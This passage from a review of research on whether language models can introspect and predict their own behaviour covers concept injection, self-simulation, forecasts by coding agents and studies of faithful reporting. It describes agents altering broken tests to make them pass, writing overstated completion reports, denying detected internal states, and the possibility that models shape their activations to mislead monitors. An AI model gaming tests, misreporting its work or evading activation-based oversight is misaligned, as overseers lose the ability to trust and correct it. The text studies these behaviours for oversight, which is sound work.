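All of this evidence comes from behaviour. Binder and colleagues did not look for a simulated "Fuji" in the middle layers of a model, and leave that to later work on models with public weights, such as Llama 70B.

Even if models do simulate themselves, this may not be introspection in the ordinary sense. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would give a model privileged access, but argue that strong introspection also requires *second-order* computation, in which one internal state represents something about another. A model uses its internal states to judge whether a review is positive, but nobody concludes from this that it is examining those states. Similarly, a model could compute "Fuji" and pass the result on without representing that this is what it would say.

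The distinction matters less for forecasting, since a prediction can be accurate whichever process produced it. But it does affect what else to expect from the model, because computing an answer doesn't show why the model gives it or whether it belongs to a pattern across thousands of conversations.

A simulation can also only be as good as the description of the situation. If a developer asks an agent what it would do about a broken test but leaves out the deadline that would make it more likely to cheat, the agent will simulate the wrong situation.

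### The similarity objection

Song and colleagues' study of grammar questions suggests another explanation for why a model might predict itself better than other models can. GPT-4o and Llama 70B had different training data and may generalise differently from the same examples. Llama 70B may have been the best predictor of its own behaviour because no other model in the experiment resembled it closely. If a very similar model could have predicted Llama 70B's behaviour just as well, Llama 70B's knowledge of itself wasn't private.

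Their own results fit this explanation. Across the 21 models, the correlation between replies about grammar and sentence probabilities was weak even within a single model, never above 0.25. A model's replies showed no statistically significant tendency to match its own probabilities better than those of a sibling that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. Once the researchers controlled for similarity between models, being the same model gave no extra advantage.

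The researchers repeated the test with a simpler task, choosing the better next word, using 1,000 items from each of four kinds of text. One kind consisted of random sequences of words, so the models couldn't agree just because they all knew the right answer. Again, the researchers found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what similarity between models would explain.

These results don't contradict Binder and colleagues', because none of the 21 models was trained to predict itself, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before that training. Song and colleagues suggest the fine-tuning as one reason the two studies' results differ.

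Their criticism of the original design is harder to dismiss, because Binder and colleagues never compared a target with a near twin given the same training. Their closest test had GPT-4o predict GPT-4, but two models from the same company can still be very different. In that comparison, GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 36.2%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy.

The experiment with Claude's answers addresses the objection better, although Binder and colleagues didn't design it for that purpose. The versions of GPT-4o before and after the extra fine-tuning differed by only 1,000 training examples, and the researchers scored predictions only on prompts where the two behaved differently. The later version's predictions matched its own behaviour more often than the earlier version's. General knowledge of how such models behave would not favour one version over the other. However,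 this evidence comes from one type of change, and it was weaker for Llama 70B.

Self-simulation would produce much of the pattern that Song and colleagues found. Suppose a target and its twin give the same answer to 90% of prompts, and each can simulate itself perfectly. The target will predict its own answers with 100% accuracy, and the twin will predict the target's with 90% accuracy by reporting its own answers. The difference comes entirely from the 10% of prompts where they disagree, so those are the prompts to test. If the simulation is imperfect, the difference will be even smaller and easy to miss in an average over all prompts. A developer with access to a closely related model, such as an earlier version, might get nearly as accurate predictions by asking that model instead.

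### Training models to explain their own workings

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer more useful questions than those about a second character, including which parts of a prompt had affected an answer. They added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded the target model's answers with and without it. The predictor model saw the question with the hint and had to say whether removing the hint would change the target's answer and, if so, to what.

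The model being predicted was Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B got the whole prediction right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B after the same training. Without training, Qwen3-8B got it right 8.9% of the time. The untrained model said that the hint made a difference in 8.6% of cases, but it did in about half.

This seems to conflict with the "Are you sure?" result, where the target had no advantage in predicting whether outside influence would change its answer. The difference may be partly because Qwen3-8B also had to name its new answer, which it could get by simulating itself. When scored only on whether the answer would change, its lead over Llama-3.1-8B was smaller, at 87.0 to 70.5 on an F1 score that weights changed and unchanged answers equally. The models and the kind of pressure also differed, so it remains unclear from these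 two experiments how well a model can learn to predict when others will sway it.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models could predict the effects of *activation patching*, in which researchers replace some of a model's activations during one run with activations from another. For example, they might run the model on "Paris is the capital of" but insert activations from "Rome is the capital of", and see whether the answer changes from France to Italy. The trained Qwen3-8B correctly predicted the result for itself 64.0% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B correctly predicted the result for Qwen3-8B 54.1% of the time.

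A third task was to describe what a pattern of activations represents. If a pattern is active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". The target was Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers compared with several related models. The scores below run up to 100. For single features, a language model rated each description against a reference. For whole activations, the score measures how well the description predicts where in a text the pattern is active.

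| Model giving the description | Single features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (the previous version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained to follow instructions) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after training to convert the activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The previous version described the target's activations about as well as the target itself did, as we would expect if the similarity objection is correct. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did far worse until the researchers trained a component to convert the target's activations into the 70B model's format.

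That improvement suggests a simple reason for much of the self-advantage on this task. The researchers insert the target's activations into the predictor as if they were a word of the prompt. A copy of the target already uses numbers in that format, while an unrelated model has to learn to translate them. This compatibility gives the copy an advantage without requiring it to inspect itself. But compatibility can't explain the result with hints, where both models received only text.

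Compatibility also reduces the training data needed. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on single features, while Qwen3-8B reached only 35% of its own. A developer with few examples therefore has more reason to train a copy of the target than to train a different model.

Li and colleagues kept the target model fixed and trained a copy of it, so each "self-explanation" describes the original model, not the copy that produced it. This avoids the problem that training a model to predict itself can change its behaviour, but it also means that the best predictor was always a model nearly identical to the target.

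Researchers disagree about what such training does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, argues that fine-tuning draws out and refines an ability the model already has. Singh and colleagues warn that it may instead give the model a mechanism for one particular task. Both could be partly right. Outsiders gained less from the same examples, so the target must have had some advantage before training, but that may have been only its ability to answer the original questions. The training could have taught it a narrow way to use that ability in predictions, which would explain why the skill didn't carry over to other kinds of self-knowledge.

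### Reporting preferences and habits from training

Other experiments give a model a new tendency and then ask the model to describe it. Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned models to make choices using particular weights for different attributes. A model choosing between flats, for example, might learn to give a lot of weight to rent, a little to size and none to the view. When asked afterwards how much weight they gave each attribute, the models gave accurate numerical answers. Further training in explaining their choices made the answers more accurate, including for decisions that the models hadn't learned to make through fine-tuning.

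The weights were random, so the models couldn't have inferred them from general knowledge of how people choose flats. But a model could still report them accurately in two ways. It might inspect the weighing process while it makes a choice. Or the fine-tuning that changed its choices might also have stored a fact such as "I care mostly about rent", which the model later recalls as it would the capital of France. Singh and colleagues note that Plunkett's results allow for this second possibility.

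To test whether a model inspects its decision process or relies on a stored fact about it, researchers could try altering its activations during a decision so that size matters more than rent, without changing its parameters. A model that inspects the process should then report the new priorities, while one that relies on a stored fact should report the old ones. A stored fact is good enough for prediction as long as it stays true, but later training could change the behaviour without updating the fact.

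Accurate reports of the weights also don't show that the model has privileged access to them. An outsider with enough records of the model's choices could estimate the weights with ordinary statistics, by checking how often the model picks the cheaper flat when it is also the smaller one. A fair test would compare the model's report with an estimate made from the same choices that trained it.

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models could describe habits they had learned. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code produced statements such as "The code I write is insecure". Song and colleagues suggest that the original training text may already have linked this kind of code with descriptions of it as dangerous. A model could then produce a true statement about itself based on an association learned from text about other people's code. This explanation applies less well to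 Plunkett's random weights, because no earlier text could have linked them to a description.

A true description of a habit is much less specific than a prediction of a choice. An agent fine-tuned on records of altered tests might correctly say that it alters tests but be unable to say how often or in which projects.

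## Introspective reports from models not trained to introspect

Language models and people both answer questions about themselves without special training, but a fluent answer doesn't show that the speaker has introspected. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to judge articles of clothing laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the rightmost article about four times as often as the leftmost. They attributed their choices to the quality of the fabric and, when asked, denied that position had mattered.

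### Why the observer matters

The clothing experiment shows that people can be wrong about their reasons, but not whether they know more about those reasons than a stranger does. Nisbett and Wilson tested that by showing people lists of words, some of which changed their answers to later questions. The subjects guessed which words had influenced them, and outside observers guessed which words would have an effect. The observers' guesses were unrelated to the words' real effects but closely matched the subjects' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same everyday theories about what influences people.

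As with models, subjects' self-knowledge is the difference between their score and the observers' score, so even subjects who are usually wrong may have some. If subjects correctly identify 30% of the influences on them and observers identify only 10%, the subjects know something that the observers don't.

Both groups did very badly in the word experiment, so it can't show how they would compare on influences that are easier to notice. It also tested explanations of past answers, not predictions, and a shopper who can't say why she prefers the item on the right might still predict that she will choose it.

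### Reports of sampling temperature

Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan argued in 2025 that a language model had introspected, in a modest sense, when it wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly classified its temperature setting as high or low. Song and colleagues repeated the test with two OpenAI models and two Google models, asking for a factual, a "crazy" or an unspecified kind of sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Each model wrote 567 sentences, three at each of 21 temperature settings for every combination of style and subject.

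The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often when the sentence was about a fictional creature.

The researchers then had each model judge the temperature of sentences from the other models, using only sentences written at clearly high or low temperatures. Models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and neither did better than guessing. As in Nisbett and Wilson's word experiment, those judging themselves and those judging others shared a plausible but inaccurate theory.

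Temperature is hard for a model to detect because the sampling software applies it to probabilities the model has already computed, and the model never receives the setting as an input. Its own sentence could still provide evidence, because at high temperatures the software more often draws words to which the model gave a low probability. Another model would have to estimate those probabilities. The four models apparently did not use this advantage, but the result is only weak evidence about facts that a model does compute, such as which of two options it favours.

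### Introspect-Bench

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a kind of self-knowledge closer to predicting choices. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks in which models must make predictions without writing out any reasoning.

| Task | What the model has to do | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Kth word | Predict the word at a given position, from first to tenth, in its own answer | 200 |
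| Ethical dilemmas | Predict which of two actions it would choose after reasoning at length | 196 |
| Prompt reconstruction | Work out which of five wordings of a question led to a given answer | 200 |
| Heads Up | Write ten indirect clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word | 200 |

The researchers tested ten models. The next table gives the three best averages, the lowest, the mean of all ten, and a row the researchers label "Self Introspection". All figures are percentages.

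| Model | Kth word | Dilemmas | Prompt reconstruction | Heads Up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57.0 | 58.6 | 60.7 | 91.4 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4 | 70.3 | 42.2 | 93.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 63.0 | 47.1 | 99.2 | 66.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 38.2 | 54.1 | 36.3 | 94.5 | 55.8 |
| Mean of the ten models | 52.3 | 62.5 | 43.4 | 95.3 | 63.4 |
| "Self Introspection" | 54.6 | 68.7 | 39.1 | 94.4 | 64.2 |

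No model was best at everything, and Heads Up was too easy to show differences between them. Naphade and colleagues found that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

The "Self Introspection" row appears to average the cases in which models judged themselves. If so, models judging themselves scored above the mean on the two tasks about future behaviour, by about six points on the dilemmas and two on the Kth word, and slightly below it on the other two tasks.

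This is weaker evidence of privileged access than it seems, because the outside models had no examples of the target's behaviour, unlike those in Binder and colleagues' study, and the comparison doesn't control for similarity between models. The Kth-word scores are also far higher than Binder and colleagues' trained GPT-4o achieved for words after the first in its answer, so the two studies' word tests are probably not comparable.

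A further test with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 compared three answers to each dilemma: the choice the model made after reasoning, its prediction of that choice, and a "gut" answer given immediately. The researchers measured the distance between answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the probability of each action after reasoning and q is its probability in the prediction or the gut answer. Suppose the model chooses action A 80% of the time after reasoning. A prediction of 70% is at a distance of 0.03, and a gut answer that favours A only 40% of the time is at a distance of 0.33. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its gut answers were.

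Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its longer-term behaviour. But this comparison has no outside predictor, and a simpler explanation is that asking a model what it would decide after careful thought may make it consider the dilemma more carefully. The researchers' own study of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, supports this. They examined its *attention*, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. The request for a prediction spread attention more widely over the text, and copying that pattern into a gut answer reproduced 24% of the shift between the two answers. The researchers suggest that wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as reasoning does. The prediction would then be a better quick judgement about the dilemma, and could be a useful forecast that takes little compute, even if the model has no self-knowledge.

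### Games that require self-prediction

Models learn from text full of people describing their inner lives, so they can produce convincing introspective answers from memory. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore inferred self-knowledge from what 17 models did in two games. He adapted the idea from animal research, where psychologists let an animal decline a trial and check whether it declines the trials it would have failed.

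In the Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate each answer 50 questions, and the model learns which ones the teammate got right. The model then chooses whether to answer each new question or delegate it to the teammate. A good player delegates questions it would get wrong. Ackerman compared these decisions with the model's earlier results on the same questions, after removing the effect of signs of difficulty that anyone could see. The remaining correlations reached 0.3 to 0.5 at most and varied between sets of questions. Newer models tended to do better, but models also relied heavily on the visible signs of difficulty.

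The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own choice. Ackerman tells the model that its previous answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. Suppose the model would normally choose B 70% of the time, C 20%, and A and D 5% each. If it can predict its own choice, it will avoid B and usually choose C.

A model that picks one of the four options at random will also avoid B 75% of the time. Ackerman therefore compared the change rate with the rate when he told the model only that its answer had been lost. He also checked whether the new answer was the model's likely second choice, and whether its answers had become more random. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed on both sets of questions in a way that no alternative strategy could explain.

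These three models could use a prediction of their own answer without being asked to state it. That prediction may not have been private, since another strong model might also have guessed that the answer was B.

### Planting a state and asking about it

In the tests so far, researchers could only infer a model's internal state from its behaviour. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic instead set part of the state himself, so that he knew the right answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes this method, *concept injection*, which works as follows:

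1. The researcher runs the model on text that involves a concept and records the activations at one layer. Subtracting the activations for a neutral text leaves a list of numbers, or vector, v, that represents the concept.
2. In a new conversation, the researcher adds this vector to the model's activations at that layer, h, with a chosen strength α, so that they become h + αv.
3. The prompt explains that researchers can inject "thoughts" and asks whether the model detects one, and if so, what it is about.

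In one trial, Lindsey made a vector from text in capital letters and injected it into Claude Opus 4.1. The model reported an unexpected pattern that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection at the start of its answer, before it had written anything it could have inferred the concept from. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. They were the most capable models Lindsey tested in 2025, and later models may do better.

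An outsider who reads only the prompt can't match this, because the prompt is the same with and without the injection. The design therefore rules out the kind of guessing that explained the temperature reports. But an outsider who records the model's activations could easily find the vector.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that influence must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state. If a researcher stimulates the activations for "love" and asks a model what it is thinking about, the model may begin with "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because that word has become more likely. A yes-or-no question about unexpected thoughts makes this shortcut harder, since there is no obvious reason why the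 vector for "love" would make "yes" more likely. Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

Another of Lindsey's experiments produced something closer to a report about a choice. He wrote the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations that came before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer depended on an earlier internal state, and the second answer was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word both times.

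### Detecting an injection without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large models with public weights, using 821 concepts. The table gives the range of results across the layers where they injected the vectors, counting only coherent answers.

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms without injection |
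|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

There were too few trials without injection to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent.

"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial knowledge of the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

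Two further experiments support the view that models detect an injection and name its concept in different ways. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer, the detection rate hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in the later layers. Wrong guesses also came earlier, about 12 words into the answer, compared with 15 to 43 words for correct ones, depending on the layer. A vector left in place during the answer makes the model more likely to write about its concept, so the right word may simply appear as the answer gets longer.

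Some of the detections may reflect a general tendency to say "yes". At one layer and strength, Qwen also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore base their case on layers where the model reported its own injections more often than it agreed with any of these false claims.

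### Injections and strange prompts

Singh and colleagues argue that a model could pass such tests by noticing that something is unusual, without detecting that anyone has changed its activations. They added trials with an unusual prompt but no direct change to the activations. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injection in these trials too.

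The prompt in that test gave the models no option to report a strange instruction. When the researchers added this as a third option, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also passed the basic test and failed the three-option version.

Singh and colleagues make a more damaging criticism of experiments in which models predict labels computed from their own activations. In one such experiment, by Ji-An and colleagues, the models labelled sentences about right and wrong behaviour, and the labels also followed the meaning of the sentences. When Singh and colleagues broke that link by scrambling the moral labels used to define the measurement, accuracy fell almost to the level reached by always giving the most common answer.

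A similar experiment used prompts that contradict what a model learned in training, for example by claiming that Rome is the capital of France. Llama 3 70B had to classify the internal strength of its original belief into one of three levels, and was right 46% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only the model's input representations of "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time.

This second criticism doesn't apply to concept injection, where the text contains no clue. The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as introspection. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) hold that detecting an internal anomaly is introspective if the report depends on the anomaly, arises internally and doesn't simply translate the change into an answer. They also use a harder test, in which the prompt contains ten labelled words and they inject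 a vector at one of them or at none. The model has to give the label of that word or answer "none", so a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't help.

On average, Gemma-3-12B found the right word in 66% of trials, Qwen3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 44%. Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. Injecting random vectors of the same size brought accuracy below chance, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the change. But Zou and colleagues had selected the 300 concepts that models located best in preliminary trials. False alarms were also common in some versions. With digits in random order as labels, Llama named a word in 87% of trials without an injection.

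Zou and colleagues then found a small group of attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) that affect whether the model reports an injection, and one or two others that help select the word it names. When the researchers redirected the second group to a different word, the models most often named that word instead. These reports depend on internal states. But because the ordinary text never changes, the task can't show whether a model could tell an injection from a strange instruction.

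### When a model denies what it detects

A model may also detect an injection and deny it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, found features in Gemma-3-27B that produce "no" by default, and others that respond to an injected vector by suppressing that default. When the researchers removed a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing requests, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

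The ability depends on training that has no obvious connection to introspection. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues then examined OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of its training. Training the model to imitate good answers wasn't enough for it to distinguish trials with an injection from those without one. It began to do so only after preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one.

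The wording of the prompt can have as large an effect. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that denied injections when asked, although its intermediate layers contained clear signs of detecting them. Those signs faded in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work in AI systems raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

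A model's statement that it notices nothing unusual is therefore poor evidence that it has detected nothing. When a developer compares two versions of an agent, one could report many more unusual states than the other only because it says "yes" more readily.

### Accurate reports that ignore the state they describe

A report can also be accurate without depending on the state it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found this in small models trained to report their own internal values, such as the activation of one neuron at a particular word. The reports closely followed the real values on ordinary text. But when the researchers replaced the value during a run, most reports of activity in the later layers didn't change with it. The models must have been using other signals that usually accompany the neuron's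 activity.

Tang and colleagues call this *causal bypass*. They reduced it by training the models on replaced values as well as natural ones. The training also improved reports of natural values, especially on unfamiliar material such as Bengali text, where the usual signals were less reliable. An agent's prediction of its own choice could fail in the same way when something unusual changes its behaviour.

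If models could deliberately change their internal states, they might mislead outsiders who use activations to predict them. Lindsey found that Claude models represented a word such as "aquariums" more strongly when told to think about it while writing an unrelated sentence than when told not to. That instruction named the word, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) concealed the target. Over 50 turns, a model repeatedly wrote the same sentence and received a score computed from its activations, such as how positive they were. It was told only to maximise the score.

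In one set of these tests, the measured positivity rose over the session even when the score was random or rewarded negativity. Aoki and colleagues found some statistically significant effects of the feedback across four models and three datasets, but they were small and inconsistent. These models, at least, showed no reliable ability to control a hidden feature of their own activations.

### From internal states to choices

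Even a report that depends on the right internal state may be of little use for predicting what a model will do. Suppose a certain state occurs in 10% of a coding agent's sessions. The agent alters a broken test in 80% of the sessions with that state and in 10% of the others, or 17% of all sessions. Suppose also that the agent reports the state in 20% of the sessions where it occurs, which is about the success rate of Lindsey's best models, and never reports it when it is absent.

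When the agent reports the state, the probability that it will alter the test rises from 17% to 80%, which is useful for the developer to know. But when it reports nothing, the probability falls only to 15.7%. The developer would have a warning before only about 9% of alterations.

This example assumes that the agent can identify the state, but Lederman and Mahowald's models usually detected only that something was unusual. A developer can't predict from that whether the agent will alter a test, refuse the job or carry on as normal. Lederman and Mahowald also caution that their findings cover only injections, and that self-knowledge of preferences may work differently.

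An agent that has learned to get tests to pass by any means would be in a normal state when it alters a test, so even a perfect anomaly detector would not flag the decision. The decision may also depend on an error message that the agent sees an hour after it answered the question. To find out whether an agent's statements predict its choices, a developer has to compare the statements with what the agent then does.

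## What agents say they will do and what they do

Researchers have compared what agents say with what they do for three kinds of statement: forecasts of success, descriptions of values and habits, and promises not to misbehave. Most of these studies have no outside predictor, so they measure consistency, the agreement between a model's statements and its behavior. They can't show privileged access, because an outsider might have predicted the behavior just as well.

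### Forecasts of success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models how likely they were to succeed at 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of repairs to real software projects. Separate copies of the model that did the repair made the forecasts. They could read the project's files but not run or change any code. One copy gave a forecast before the repair and another after reading the finished repair. A third also read the finished repair, but was told to look for bugs before giving its forecast.

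| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast before | Average forecast after | After looking for bugs | Best Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.26 |

Forecasting 50% for every task would give a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than all three agents' own forecasts. Forecasting each agent's success rate for every task would give scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. A developer with a representative record of an agent's past results can therefore forecast better than the agent without looking at the task.

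A useful forecast should also separate the tasks an agent will complete from those it won't. Given one success and one failure picked at random, Claude's advance forecast was higher for the success 64% of the time, GPT's 62% and Gemini's 53%, where guessing gives 50%. When the models forecast after reading the finished repair, the figures fell slightly, to 55%, 58% and 51%, though with only 100 tasks the drop may be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code reassures the model reading it. For one repair that failed, the copy forecasting in advance estimated a 45% chance of success, because it saw a risk of getting the exact name of a browser setting wrong. The copy that saw the finished code estimated 82%.

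Forecasts made during the work were hardly better. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell slightly further on repairs that succeeded than on those that failed. By contrast, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had found that Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. The results may differ because Barkan's group asked the working agent itself, while Kaddour's group asked a separate copy that read the log.

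The three models also gave the same forecast on 87% of tasks before the work began, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. This looks like shared optimism about what AI agents can do. Kaddour and colleagues ran one small test with an outside judge, in which GPT and Gemini each assessed its own and the other's finished repairs. The two were equally good at telling GPT's successes from its failures, but Gemini was better than GPT at judging Gemini's repairs. The test covered 25 tasks, too few to show that models judge their own work better than an outside judge does, and judging finished work isn't the same as predicting it.

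An overconfident agent will accept work it should turn down. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts in turn. Each paid $1 if the model solved a programming task and cost it $1 if it failed. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect self-prediction would earn 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 kept overestimating itself despite its failures and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose, although it had become no better at telling which tasks it could solve. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so most of the losses came from inaccurate forecasts.

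Newer agents are still too optimistic. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, agents could test their work on visible cases, but hidden cases determined the score. Each model then read the log of its own run and forecast the hidden score. Every model's average forecast was too high, by 13 to 40 points, and the error was largest for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Where the hidden cases were designed to differ from the visible ones, the agents' forecasts accounted for only 27% of the gap between the two scores. At that rate, an agent that scored 80 on the visible cases and 40 on the hidden ones would forecast a hidden score of about 69.

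Agents can also underestimate their own speed. *AgentTime* (2026) had three agents forecast how long they would need for each of 222 tasks. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, but the median actual times were 13 minutes for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 10 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' median forecasts matched even though their speeds differed, which suggests that they relied on a general idea of how long such work takes, which any outsider could share.

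### Tasks that combine several skills

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether 16 models could predict their performance on questions that draw on two of eight subject areas, such as arithmetic and factual knowledge. Its measure, the *compositional calibration error*, is the error of a model's forecast on a combined task minus the error of its forecast in the main subject alone, averaged over tasks. It therefore measures how much the error grows on combined tasks, rather than the total error. If a model's forecast is 60 points off on a combined task and 10 points off in the main subject, the result is 0.50.

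In a version with 112 combined tasks, the error ranged from 0.434 to 0.758. These figures may exaggerate the problem. If each combined task counts as right or wrong, while accuracy in the single subject is an average over many questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would do badly. A model that correctly gives itself a 50% chance on every combined task would be 50 points off each time. The averages show overconfidence more clearly. Every model's mean confidence was above 73%, and its accuracy was below 54%. No outside predictor forecast the same results, so the experiment does not test for privileged access.

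Wang also tested whether models act on what they know about themselves. In each task, the models could answer, use a tool or pass the question on. The *confident failure rate* is the share of questions in a model's weak subjects that it attempted and got wrong.

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its own scores | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores by subject | 60.5% |
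| It also receives an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| Separate software decides, using the scores | 14.3% |

Much of the last drop follows from the definition, because a question that the software passes on can't count as a failure. A fairer measure is the share of all questions that end up with a right answer. The software raised that share from 37.3% to 47.5% when whoever received the passed-on questions was right about half the time. This gain is much smaller, but it came from a simple rule applied to past results.

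The models Wang tested made little use of their scores from earlier tests, while those Barkan tested acted sensibly on their own forecasts. This may be because Barkan's group asked for a probability with each decision and stated the penalty for failure. Wang instead gave the models their scores by subject, and they made some use of them only when Wang also instructed them to.

*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) used a better control for privileged access. It trained some models that work with both images and text to predict their accuracy from their own past results, and others from another model's results. On kinds of task left out of the training, learning from their own results cut the models' overestimates from 13–16 points to within 2. But when the models had to say which of two kinds of task was harder for them, they were right only 39–63% of the time,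 which is about chance, and training on their own results helped no more than training on another model's. Each model had learned roughly how good it was overall, which a developer could also tell an outsider.

### Reports after the work

An agent that says it has finished a task is reporting, not predicting, but a developer may use the report to decide what to check. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' reports with records of what the agents had done. These agents' admissions of failure were much more reliable than their claims of success. The records contradicted nine reports, all of them claims of completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion.

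Agents sometimes make false claims because they check too little. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classed 235 claims, 69.3% of the total, as overstating what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent raised a program's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The change had no effect because the program's search page still requested only 100 results. The agent had inferred the outcome from one step without testing it.

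An outside judge assesses an agent's work better than the agent does only if the judge can see evidence of success. On one task in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), a judge that read the agent's transcript accepted 40% of the changes that had made things worse. On another task, where the judge could check the work against a written specification, this failure disappeared. The agent's verdict on its own work was uninformative on both tasks, because the agent accepted its own claims without checking them.

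### Values and habits

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people express in words, from *revealed preferences*, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. A model's stated preferences are the principles it endorses when asked general questions, and its revealed preferences are the pattern of its decisions in concrete situations.

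*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' answers to two questionnaires with their behaviour in four tasks. One questionnaire measured the "Big Five" personality traits with general statements, for example about being a cautious person. The other followed the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from attitudes and intentions towards that action. It asked, for example, whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game it was about to play.

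The researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and instructions. A positive correlation means, for example, that a model acted more cautiously under the settings where it had stated a stronger intention to be cautious. The Big Five answers predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07 on the three tasks that involve deliberate behaviour. Even in people, such traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific acts. The table gives the results for the more specific questionnaire, and the table's last column shows how well behaviour in one conversation matched behaviour in another under the same settings.

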